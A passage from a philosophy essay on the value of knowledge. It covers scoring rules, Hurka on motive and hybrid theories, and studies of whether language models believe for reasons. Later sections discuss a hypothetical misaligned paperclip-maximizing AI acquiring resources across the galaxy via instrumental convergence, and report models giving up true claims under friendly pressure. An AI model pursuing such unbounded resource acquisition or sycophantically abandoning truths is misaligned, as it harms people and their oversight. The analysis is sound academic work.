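Neither objection applies if we rank the truths of each kind from most to least significant and count the first at full value, the second at half, the third at a quarter, and so on. The order in which a person learned them then makes no difference, and adding a truth with some value never lowers the total. Two truths worth 8 and 4 units total 8 + 2 = 10, and adding a third worth 6 raises the total to 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The value a truth adds still depends on what else the person knows, but that seems right for the distances, since someone who knows a thousand of them has little reason to want another.

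### Averages

We could also judge a body of knowledge by the average value of the truths in it. An archive of distances would then have a value of 0.001 however large it was, and could never be worth as much as a law.

Averaging has much worse consequences than the problem it solves. Someone who knows a thousand laws has an average value of 1,000. If she then learns a trillion distances, her average drops almost to 0.001, so by this measure she could make her knowledge about a million times better by forgetting them. Talbot points out that if we average accuracy, a mind that is certain of one truth and has no other opinions is as good as an omniscient one.

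In *Epistemic Expansions*, Carr describes a person who has a credence of 0.8 in one truth, then considers a new question and gives the true answer a credence of 0.6. She leans toward the truth on both, but her average accuracy has gone down. To protect her average, she should avoid every question she is uncertain about, and eventually hold opinions only about tautologies and contradictions.

Averages have more appeal in ethics, where they may reflect a concern for equality among people. As Talbot notes, propositions have no claim to equal treatment, so knowing one better than another is not unfair.

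### Scoring credences

The arguments about credences come from accuracy-first epistemology, a programme that treats accuracy as the measure of how good a set of credences is and tries to derive the rules of rational belief from it. The programme needs an exact measure, and a common choice is the Brier score. For each proposition X, let *v*(X) be 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and let *c*(X) be a person's credence in it. Her penalty is the sum over all the propositions:

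Brier score = Σ (*c*(X) − *v*(X))²

A credence of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

The score works well for comparing two people with opinions about the same propositions, but not for comparing a physicist with an archivist, whose opinions are about different things. Carr observes that adding up penalties makes it best to have no opinions about anything uncertain, since a person with no opinions receives no penalty. If we instead reward every credence for its distance from falsehood, any new opinion raises the total unless it is as wrong as possible.

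A compromise is to score each credence as 0.25 minus its penalty, so that a credence of 0.5 scores zero and a worse one scores below zero. Certainty of a truth then scores 0.25, while a credence of 0.501 in a truth scores 0.000999. On this scale, 251 of the 0.501 credences in Talbot's second mind together outscore one certainty.

We can let some propositions matter more by multiplying each penalty by a weight. With the numbers from the start of this section, a law would get a million times the weight of a distance. A large enough archive is still more valuable, because the weights are finite.

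Giving boring propositions a weight of zero prevents this but creates a problem for accuracy-first epistemology. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a lawn has an even number of blades of grass and a credence of 0.6 that it does not. Her credences are incoherent because they should add up to 1. The Brier score seems to explain what is wrong with them. Whichever proposition is true, her penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and it would have been only 0.50 with a credence of 0.5 in each. But if both propositions have zero weight, the penalty is zero either way and the explanation fails. Talbot concludes that accuracy-first epistemology cannot show that everyone's credences should always be coherent. This is a serious problem for that programme, though not for someone who has other reasons to value coherence or who only wants to say what knowledge is worth.

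### Importance that depends on other facts

Accuracy-first epistemologists also want a score to be *proper*, which means that each probability function expects itself to score better than any rival. If a person thinks that rain has a probability of *p*, her expected penalty for a credence of *x* is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²

and this is lowest when *x* = *p*. So the Brier score never gives her a reason to be more or less confident than she thinks the evidence warrants.

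Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose the penalty for each credence is its distance from the truth, not squared. Whichever ball is drawn, someone with a credence of 1/3 in each colour gets a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while someone with a credence of 0 in all three gets a total penalty of 1. The 1/3 believer could therefore improve her score by becoming certain that the ball will be none of the three colours, although it must be one of them.

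Fixed weights do no harm, because multiplying a penalty by a constant does not change where it is lowest. But Levinstein argues that a proposition's importance often depends on other facts. If Lyndon Johnson had lost his second campaign for the United States Senate, as he almost did, he would never have become president, and five volumes of facts about his life would not have been worth knowing. The speed of light is important because of its role in the laws of nature, and in a world with different laws it might have no special role.

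He proves that no score can allow for this while having four properties that the programme's proponents want. The score should be proper, additive (the total is the sum of separate scores for each proposition), truth-directed (moving credences closer to the truth always improves the score) and differentiable (roughly, the penalty changes smoothly with the credence).

An example shows what goes wrong. Let X be some fact about Johnson's boyhood, and let Y be the claim that he became president. Suppose that X and Y are independent and that the four possible combinations are equally likely. X has a weight of 4 where both are true and a weight of 1 everywhere else. A person who gives X a credence of 0.5 can compare her own penalties with those for a credence of 5/7, or about 0.71:

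| What is true | Weight on X | Penalty at 0.5 | Penalty at 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| X only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Y only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.44 | 0.36 |

She expects to do better with a credence of 5/7, although she knows that X is no more likely to be true than false. Her expected penalty for a credence of *x* is (5/4)(1 − *x*)² + (1/2)*x*², which is lowest at 5/7. Being overconfident lowers her expected penalty because X is weighted most heavily in a situation where it is true.

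Changing the weights solves the problem in this example but not in general. It seems more natural for X to matter whenever Johnson was president, whether or not X is true, and with a weight of 4 in both of those cases, the best credence is again 0.5. But suppose X and Y are connected, with a 40 percent chance that both are true, a 40 percent chance that neither is, and a 10 percent chance of each mixed case. X still has a probability of 0.5, yet the best credence is 0.68. A proper score has to work for every probability function, so this one failure shows that the score is not proper.

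The general proof uses the same idea. It takes two worlds that agree about X but give it different weights, and moves a little probability from one to the other. The probability of X doesn't change, so under a proper score the best credence in X shouldn't change either. But the move changes the weight the person expects X to have if true relative to if false, and this shifts the best credence. In the first example, moving 0.1 of probability from "X only" to "X and Y" raises the best credence in X from 0.71 to about 0.76.

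Levinstein sees no good solution for accuracy-first epistemologists. He thinks they can't give up truth-directedness or propriety, and that denying that importance varies is implausible. They could give up additivity, but he says nobody knows whether a suitable non-additive score exists.

### Janda's reply

*A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* (Janda 2023) proposes a score that allows varying weights and, Janda argues, has all four properties. It adjusts a person's credence before scoring it. In the first example, the weights made 5/7 the best credence for someone who thought that X had a probability of 0.5, so Janda's score treats a credence of 0.5 as if it were 5/7. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and rescales the credences in between to fit. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.5 but reports 5/7 now gets the penalty for about 0.84. Her expected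 penalty is then 0.38, higher than the 0.36 she would get by honestly reporting 0.5.

Janda accepts Levinstein's theorem and explains that the two results concern different constructions. Levinstein applies varying weights to a score that is already proper, which makes it improper. Janda applies varying weights to a score that is improper without them, and chooses the score's distortion so that the weights cancel it.

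However, working out that 0.5 should count as 5/7 requires the probabilities of all four combinations of X and Y, so a different score must be built for each probability function. If we apply the score built for equal chances to the person for whom we moved 0.1 of probability, she expects a credence of about 0.57 in X to do better than her own 0.5. Levinstein's theorem rules out a single score on which every probability function does best by its own expected values, and the adjustment does not provide one. Janda acknowledges that requiring these probabilities is demanding and does not know how to avoid it. In the example, the adjustment also changes abruptly at 0.5, so the penalty has a sharp corner and the score is not differentiable there, although Janda counts differentiability among the properties it keeps.

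Both results are compatible with deep truths being worth more. Propriety matters when we use a score to guide how confident people should be. If we only want to evaluate someone's knowledge, we can use the weights that fit the actual world, in which Johnson became president and light has its special role. Additivity is more doubtful for this purpose. It implies that a set of beliefs is worth no more than its members taken one by one, so it excludes the value that Hurka finds in using some truths to explain others. It also excludes any rule on which the thousandth distance between grains of sand is worth less than the first.

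## Knowledge held only as a means, or by a mind that enjoys nothing

A chemist works out why a certain dye fades in sunlight. She has no interest in dyes or light and does the work only for her salary. If counting bottle caps paid more, she would count bottle caps. The paperclip maker's attitude to physics is much like hers, since it learns only what serves its goal. One might suspect that knowledge sought in this spirit cannot be good in itself, but there is a simple argument that the motive makes no difference:

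1. The intrinsic value of an item of knowledge depends only on its truth, its justification (including the link between the two) and its significance.
2. None of these depends on why the knower wanted the knowledge.
3. So knowledge that someone sought only as a means has as much intrinsic value as the same knowledge sought for itself.

Even if the chemist seeks knowledge only as a means, it may not be valuable only as a means, because her reasons for seeking it are different from its worth. A miser may want banknotes for their own sake, but this doesn't give them intrinsic value. And if health is good in itself, a man's health is good in itself even when he looks after it only to keep his job. Hurka points out that it can be good when someone stumbles onto valuable knowledge, just as it can be bad when someone suffers in an unforeseeable accident. If knowledge can be good when nobody was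 looking for it, it would be strange if looking for it for money made it worthless.

The second premise is true on some accounts of significance and false on others. It is true on Hurka's account, because neither of his two measures of generality depends on motive. But if a truth is significant because the inquirer is curious about it, the chemistry of dyes is significant for a curious colleague and not for the chemist. Someone who holds this view can accept the argument only if significance depends on someone else's interests rather than the inquirer's.

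Motive can also affect how much a person learns. The chemist may stop as soon as she finds a dye that holds its colour, while a curious colleague goes on to ask whether the same process fades paintings. The first chemist's knowledge is then worth less, but only because she has explained less with it. To test whether motive itself matters, we have to compare two chemists who have different motives but the same beliefs, evidence and explanations.

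The first premise is also open to doubt. Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, holds that justified belief has epistemic worth because it manifests a way of valuing accuracy. Sylvan compares Alice, who does a kind act because she values kindness, with Beatrice, who does the same act as a publicity stunt. Alice's act has more worth. The paid chemist's belief may not be like Beatrice's stunt, though, because Sylvan requires anyone who values accuracy to be disposed to hold a belief only if it is likely to be accurate given their reasons. A competent chemist has this disposition even if she works only for money. She cares whether her beliefs about dyes are right, even if she doesn't care about dyes themselves. So Sylvan's view makes attitudes relevant to the worth of belief without clearly counting against her.

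### Loving knowledge for itself

Many people will still admire the curious chemist more. Hurka can explain this by his principle that when something is good, loving it for itself is a further good. Loving it includes wanting, pursuing and taking pleasure in it, and Hurka identifies moral virtue with attitudes of this kind. The curious chemist has both the knowledge and the love of it. The paid chemist lacks the love, but this does not make the paid chemist's knowledge less valuable.

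Hurka adds that such an attitude is always worth less than its object. Compassion for someone's pain is good, but it cannot be as good as the pain is bad. Otherwise, a situation with both pain and compassion would be no worse than one with neither. If the chemist's knowledge is worth 10 units, loving it must be worth less than 10. The curious chemist's total is then below 20, and the paid chemist's 10 units are more than half of it.

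This rule is more convincing for compassion than for knowledge. Suppose a scholar spends her life on a question out of pure love of truth, and the answer turns out to be unimportant. Some people will think her devotion was better than what she learned. Hurka could reply that she was devoted to the important truth she hoped to find rather than the unimportant one she found. This reply is reasonable but makes the rule harder to test. The claim that love of knowledge is a separate good doesn't depend on the rule.

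### Hybrid theories

Other philosophers think knowledge has little or no value unless the person who has it also has the right attitude toward it. Derek Parfit observed that hedonism seems to allow an ideal life of mindless pleasures, while a list of objective goods seems to allow an excellent life without pleasure. He suggested that what is good for someone may be to have things such as knowledge and love while strongly wanting them. Susan Wolf has a similar theory of what makes a life meaningful, and Shelly Kagan explores the view that well-being consists in enjoying objective goods.

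Philosophers call these hybrid theories. On a radical version, neither knowledge nor a positive attitude to it has any value alone. On a moderate version, each has some value alone, and the combination has more than their sum. A third possibility is that the two values simply add up. The numbers in this table are invented, and they give the complete state 10 units on all three views:

| View | Knowledge without love of it | Love of knowledge one lacks | Both together |
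|---|---|---|---|
| Radical hybrid | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate hybrid | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Simple addition | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The paid chemist is in the first column. All three views imply that loving her knowledge would improve her state, but they differ on how much value it already has.

In *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) first objects that these theories are less subjective than they seem. Someone whose pleasure while reading poetry comes from eating chocolate does not get the special value of enjoying the poetry. The pleasure has to fit the poetry, which means enjoying the poetry for what makes it good. Whether a pleasure fits its object does not depend on any further attitude the reader has. So hybrid theorists already accept at least one objective good, and they have no general reason to deny that knowledge is another.

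Hurka's second objection uses an example much like that of the chemist. He imagines that Picasso painted and Tiger Woods played golf only for money, and that either would have counted blades of grass if it had paid better. He also supposes that their lives were otherwise full of pleasure, so that we don't judge them worse for being joyless. He thinks their lives would still be considerably better than if they had earned the same money by counting grass, whereas a radical hybrid theory implies that the painting and the golf would add nothing.

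Our judgement of Picasso may partly reflect what his paintings do for other people. To exclude this, suppose the chemist works out why the dye fades, tells nobody, and dies within the hour. It still seems better that she understood it than that she spent her last day counting bottle caps, though the difference is less striking than in Picasso's case. The example suggests that her knowledge has some value, but it doesn't show how much.

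Hurka also argues that the attitude has value without the knowledge. Aristotle presumably took pleasure in what he wrongly believed was his knowledge of the laws of motion. Hurka thinks this pleasure was significantly good, because it was a fitting response to the knowledge Aristotle thought he had. If each part has significant value alone, we may lose only that part's value when it is missing, so we have little reason to think that the combination adds further value. Hurka allows that a very moderate hybrid theory may still be true.

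A life with no enjoyment is a harder case. Alexander Sarch imagines a person who, through a genetic fluke, cannot feel pleasure or pain but achieves many remarkable things. Sarch thinks this life is better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry, and that seems right. The achiever's life still seems bleak, and Hurka suggests this may be because a good matters more the less of it a life contains. If so, a little pleasure could improve this life more than another achievement would, even if every achievement has value.

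Hybrid theories of well-being are about what is good for the person who has the knowledge. Kagan allows that knowledge without enjoyment can make a life better even though it does nothing for the person's well-being. So even if a radical hybrid theory is true, and the paperclip maker gains no well-being from knowing physics it does not enjoy, it may still be good that its knowledge exists.

### Thermometers and evidence

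If knowledge can be valuable without enjoyment, a machine may still lack the valuable kind and only be reliable, like a thermometer, whose accuracy Hurka thinks adds little value to the world. In his first Oxford lecture, he explains the difference by the exercise of reason, which philosophers since Plato have valued for itself. Someone exercises reason when she has evidence that gives a belief a high probability, say 0.95, and holds the belief because of that evidence.

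A thermometer has no evidence, no beliefs and presumably no experiences, and any of these lacks could explain why its readings seem worthless in themselves. The philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp is a better test of whether evidence matters, because Truetemp has beliefs and experiences and lacks only evidence. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, and he accepts them without knowing why they occur to him. His belief that it is 40 degrees outside seems worth less than the same belief held by someone who has checked, but perhaps more than a thermometer's reading. This supports Hurka's claim that evidence matters, and it suggests that having a belief matters too.

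We can apply the distinction to three devices that monitor a furnace. The first displays the reading from a single sensor. The second displays the average from three sensors, which makes it a more accurate thermometer. The third detects that one sensor still shows 900 degrees although the fuel has been off for a week, infers that the sensor is broken, and excludes its reading. The third device appears to do something different from the other two, since it uses stored information about furnaces to decide whether a reading is good evidence. Hurka says that a person can exercise reason without reasoning consciously, as long as she holds her beliefs because she has reason to hold them. The third device could meet that condition if it has beliefs at all.

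### Whether AI systems believe things for reasons

Most recent experiments on this question use large language models. One philosophical view is that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on part of this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including cases about whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For each case they asked for 16 responses, such as probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones.

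This is good evidence that capable models act as if they have beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they believe things for reasons, because someone who always acted on her hunches could be just as consistent.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on three models that is closer to Hurka's distinction. They asked factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and sometimes added a false claim, such as that it is New York. While a model was reasoning, they measured how often they could decode each answer from its internal states. A positive score meant that the true answer was dominant. For Google's Gemma, the median score was 0.45 with nothing added and 0.34 when they merely mentioned the wrong answer in a neutral sentence.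 It fell to −0.22 when they attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when they attributed it to *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Strengthening one answer inside the models steered their final answers in 67 to 85 percent of attempts.

So the internal states that shape the answer respond to how trustworthy a source is, unlike a thermometer's reading. But the response is crude, since even the anonymous post made the false answer dominant in Gemma, which had answered these questions correctly without it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also count any representation that guides the answer as a belief, whether or not the model takes it to be true.

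Models can also give up well-supported claims for bad reasons. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) challenged 16 models on five well-established truths without offering evidence against them. In some conversations, a model agreed that it and the user were friends and that friends should trust each other, then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the newer models resisted for longer. The paper does not conclude that models have no beliefs. People also say false things to please their friends, and it is unclear whether the model changed its belief or only its answer, but if its belief did change, evidence was not the reason.

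Sceptics draw a stronger conclusion. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that these systems have no internal way of checking claims or maintaining beliefs, so they substitute plausible wording for justification. The Barcelona conversations fit this description, but the effect of a source's credibility on Gemma's internal states is hard to fully reconcile with it.

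In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models fail to base their actions on their explanations. In one task, a model chose settings to make programs run faster, and its choices worked 31 percentage points more often than its explanations were right. One change sped up a program, but not by reducing memory delays, which was the model's explanation. In the other task, tuning the training of a machine-learning system, about 90 percent of its explanations were right but only about 60 percent of its actions succeeded.

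These results show that a model's fluent explanation is poor evidence of why its choice works, but the choice may still have been based on evidence. A doctor can know from trials that a drug works without understanding why, and may even have a false theory of how it works. Similarly, someone may correctly diagnose a fault that she can't repair. So Chacón Sartori's experiments are stronger evidence that the model lacks understanding than that it lacks all knowledge.

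### Evidence of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding in the internal workings of language models. They distinguish three levels: unifying different descriptions of a thing under one concept, representing how things stand in the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts.

At the first level, researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. At the second level, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When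 they altered this record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

The third level is the most relevant to the value of physics. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that start again from zero after 112, as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorized its examples and did badly on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it began to get nearly all the new sums right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle of 113 steps. Turning 55 steps and then 71 makes 126, which is one full circle and 13 more steps. The network had replaced a long list of separate facts with one procedure that generates them, much as a physical theory can replace a table of observations.

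A sceptic can reply that finding a pattern inside a system does not show that the system understands it. Scientists can find jet streams in the output of a climate model, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello model's record of the board has a simple form and that changing it changes the model's moves in the expected way. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers are only reading the record into the model, but it does not settle whether using such a record is enough to understand anything.

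Beckmann and Queloz also stress that large models use many mechanisms at once, some of them shallow. To add 36 and 59, Claude combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In other cases, a mechanism that correctly follows a logical rule is overridden by one that responds to whether the premises sound plausible. A right answer is therefore not enough to show whether a principle or a collection of shortcuts produced it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues more cautiously that models are highly competent at many tasks without having human-like minds, and warns against treating fluency as evidence of belief.

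The best current models therefore seem to do more than thermometers do, but less consistently than a careful scientist. These findings show what is possible in a machine, but they may not apply to the paperclip maker, which is a different and far more powerful system. If it checked its sensors against its theory, as the third furnace device does, it would clearly fall on the right side of Hurka's line.

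### Whether value requires consciousness

None of these experiments shows whether a model has experiences. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues started from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, but they tested only one and say they did not evaluate consciousness itself.

This matters if Henry Sidgwick was right that nothing is ultimately good apart from consciousness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he considers someone who would rather know the truth than rely on comforting fictions, even if the truth is more painful. Sidgwick thought this person prefers a relation between the mind and the world, rather than a better feeling. On reflection, Sidgwick could justify valuing that relation only by the happiness it tends to bring.

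One can accept that value requires consciousness without accepting Sidgwick's hedonism, and G. E. Moore eventually took a position like this. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he judged that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. But in *Ethics* (1912) he suggested that every intrinsic good contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, while still denying that pleasure is the only good. On such a view, knowledge can have value beyond the pleasure it brings, but only in a mind that has experiences.

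Such a view should require only that the knower be able to bring what she knows to mind consciously, not that she be thinking of it at the time. A physicist still knows the laws of motion when she is asleep, and it would be odd if her knowledge lost its value every night.

Sarch's joyless achiever doesn't count against this version, because a person who feels no pleasure or pain may still see, think and notice that a proof works. To test this version, we have to imagine a machine that does everything the achiever does but has no experiences. Hurka's reasons for valuing knowledge, that it exercises reason and matches a mind to the world, do not explicitly require experience. But his examples are all of conscious people, and our judgements about them may depend on their being conscious.

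Unlike an unread book, the paperclip maker connects its beliefs, revises them and acts on them. If these activities are what make knowledge good, its knowledge has value. Someone could object that they are good only when the world makes sense from some point of view, and it is hard to find a further example that would settle the disagreement. If the objection is right and the paperclip maker has no experiences, neither its knowledge of physics nor its knowledge of its inventory has intrinsic value.

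## What a misaligned AI would have reason to learn

The paperclip maker in the example has a unified physical theory only by stipulation. One might doubt that a machine that cares only about paperclips would ever acquire such a theory, since it might stop learning once it knew a great deal about wire.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known argument that it would learn much more. Bostrom first argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve almost any goal, including calculating the digits of pi. He then argues that some intermediate goals help with many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. One is better cognition, since an agent that reasons well and has relevant information makes better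 decisions. Another is better technology, which turns the same materials and energy into more of whatever the agent wants. An AI calculating pi needs computers and one making paperclips needs mills, but both have reason to learn engineering because they need power, cooling and protection from accidents.

Bostrom leaves the further step to physics mostly implicit. He argues for better technology without saying how much theory it takes, and an engineer can get a long way by trial and error. The natural reply is that an engineer who knows physics can tell which trials to skip. Bostrom also qualifies the claim about knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent that doesn't value understanding for its own sake has no general reason to seek understanding it can't use.

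### What information is worth to an agent that only uses it

Decision theory has a rule for when such an agent should stop inquiring, which Bostrom states in a note:

value of information = expected result of the best choice made with it − expected result of the best choice made without it

Suppose the paperclip maker has to choose between two designs for a mill. Design A will yield either 100 tonnes of paperclips or none, with equal probability, depending on how a new alloy behaves. Design B will yield 60 tonnes for certain. Without further research, A has an expected yield of 50 tonnes, so the machine builds B. If it could first find out how the alloy behaves, it would build A if A would succeed and B otherwise. It would then get 100 tonnes half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. Full information is therefore worth 20 tonnes. If the research would use up enough steel and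 energy to make 25 tonnes of paperclips, the machine builds B without learning how the alloy behaves.

The depth of the truth makes no difference to this calculation. The alloy's behaviour might follow from an undiscovered law that covers all solids, or it might be a quirk of one batch of metal. If only this choice of mill is at stake, either truth is worth 20 tonnes.

Partial information is worth less. A test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 10 tonnes, because A's expected yield rises to 80 after a good result and the machine chooses B after a bad one. A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even after a good result A's expected yield is only 60, which B offers anyway. In the idealized model, information never has negative value, but it has no value if it will never affect a decision.

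To an AI that only wants to make paperclips, a law that settles a thousand choices about how to make them is worth up to a thousand times as much as a fact that settles one. General truths therefore tend to have high instrumental value, which is some reason to expect the AI to look for them. But a general truth that settles none of its choices is worth no more to it than a count of grains of sand.

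### How scale changes the calculation

The machine has to make a discovery only once and can then use it wherever it builds. Bostrom argues that an advanced machine could have an enormous amount of material to build with, since self-copying spacecraft could spread through much of the observable universe with little effort beyond launching the first one.

The stars of the Milky Way have a mass of around 10<sup>41</sup> kilograms, enough for about 10<sup>44</sup> one-gram paperclips if the machine could use all of it. A discovery that made it one part in a billion more efficient would then yield 10<sup>35</sup> extra paperclips, more than it could make from ten million planets the size of the Earth. Learning to fuse hydrogen and helium into iron on a large scale would be worth far more. Only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass is iron and nearly all the rest is hydrogen and helium, so a machine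 that could do this could make hundreds of times as many paperclips as one that used only the iron it found.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a mind that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying recipes and every technology that had the slightest chance of helping, and then make the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time. One galaxy is a billionth of its resources, so the exploration is worthwhile if the mind expects it to raise the value of the cheesecake it makes from the rest by more than about a billionth.

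This is a strong reason to expect the machine to do a great deal of fundamental research. On the figures above, even a one-in-a-million chance of a one-in-a-billion gain is worth more than ten Earths. The machine might already be nearly sure that, say, nothing left to discover about neutrinos would help it make wire, but it would have to be extraordinarily sure before the research stopped being worthwhile.

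But the same reasoning also favours trivial truths. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, because every check has some small value to it. So an agent with large resources has reason to learn anything that might conceivably help it achieve its goal, and for some goals this is mostly counting and measuring.

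### Prediction without laws

A machine that designs mills needs to predict how they will behave, but it may be able to do so without a deep theory. Kepler used the shapes of the planets' orbits to predict their positions decades before Newton explained those shapes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would go from the first kind of knowledge to the second. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded only the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

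Next they tested whether the network had learned anything like gravitation. They trained it further on one percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the program found cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. The task was feasible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

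Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to make legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as their task required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the result for planets depends on how the network is built. They represented positions as continuous quantities and varied how many past positions the network could use. With a hundred, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With two, the reverse was true.

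The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's motion satisfies

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

so a network that has only two positions to work with can hardly predict the third without computing something equivalent to the force. It doesn't follow that the network has a general law of gravitation. The more important finding for a machine that wants only to predict is that the network with the longer memory, which used ellipses, predicted more accurately. The shallower description was better for the job.

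An ellipse no longer predicts a planet's orbit well when conditions change, for example if another star passes close by. Liu and colleagues suspect that reliable prediction in radically new conditions requires understanding the underlying mechanism. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth by the range of changes under which an explanation still holds, and there are some mathematical results about when an agent needs that depth.

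Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must contain an accurate predictive model of its surroundings if it is good at enough goals that take many steps. Suppose an action leads to a certain outcome with probability *P*. The agent can handle goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then we can work out *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

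√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the outcome's probability *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. With ten thousand steps instead of a hundred, the error is below 0.01. But if *P* is 0.001, the bound for a hundred steps is almost five times *P* itself, so the agent need not know that the outcome ever happens. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model.

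The theorem assumes the agent can observe its surroundings completely, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot. In both cases, the guaranteed model is a set of probabilities that one thing will follow another. A vast table of these probabilities would satisfy the theorem, since the proof does not require the entries to be derivable from a few laws.

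An earlier result comes closer to showing that an agent must learn explanations. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps choosing well under a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned roughly what causes what. It needs to have learned only the causes of things its success depends on. The proof also covers only decisions that don't alter the surroundings, such as making a diagnosis, so it does not directly apply to a machine that digs mines.

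Still, the paperclip maker would need to build on thousands of planets with different gravity, temperatures and ores. Testing every design in every place would take a lot of resources, and the machine could work out most of what it needed in advance from a few laws. So a machine that keeps meeting new conditions has a good reason to want deep theory, though one that runs a single mill in steady conditions may have little use for it.

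### What AI systems can already do

The network that learned orbits learned only from positions, but the leading AI systems of 2026 have learned from much of what physicists have written, and they can use it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics, such as calculating the size of the disturbances that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human hints, for under three dollars each on average, and it still solved 46 without web access. Several of its answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right, because the experts had made mistakes.

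The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. This is a small version of finding a law from data, but the failure is only weak evidence about that ability, because the solution depended partly on a play on the question's wording.

AI agents have also proved very general theorems. Chandra and colleagues mention two from 2026. One is that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. The other is about an infinite grid in which each link is open or closed at random. When the probability of a link being open is above a critical value, the open links form an infinite connected network. The theorem is that they form no such network at exactly the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two upwards.

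Chandra and colleagues describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which adapts known methods to new cases, and report no notable breakthrough in physics by an AI working alone. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) emphasizes a different kind of step, like Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy only in discrete amounts, which nobody could have deduced from classical physics. The distinction is real, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit on AI, because AI systems only recently became able to solve major open problems in mathematics.

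These results matter for the paperclip maker mainly because they change how much work it takes to acquire knowledge. A machine that has learned from human writing does not need to rediscover Newton's laws from tables of orbits. It starts with most of human physics, acquired with almost no extra work, so even a small expected use justifies keeping it. The rule about the value of information would restrict only new research. Under that rule, a proof about the breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations might not be worth seeking, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations stop describing them at that scale.

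### Whether it would be curious

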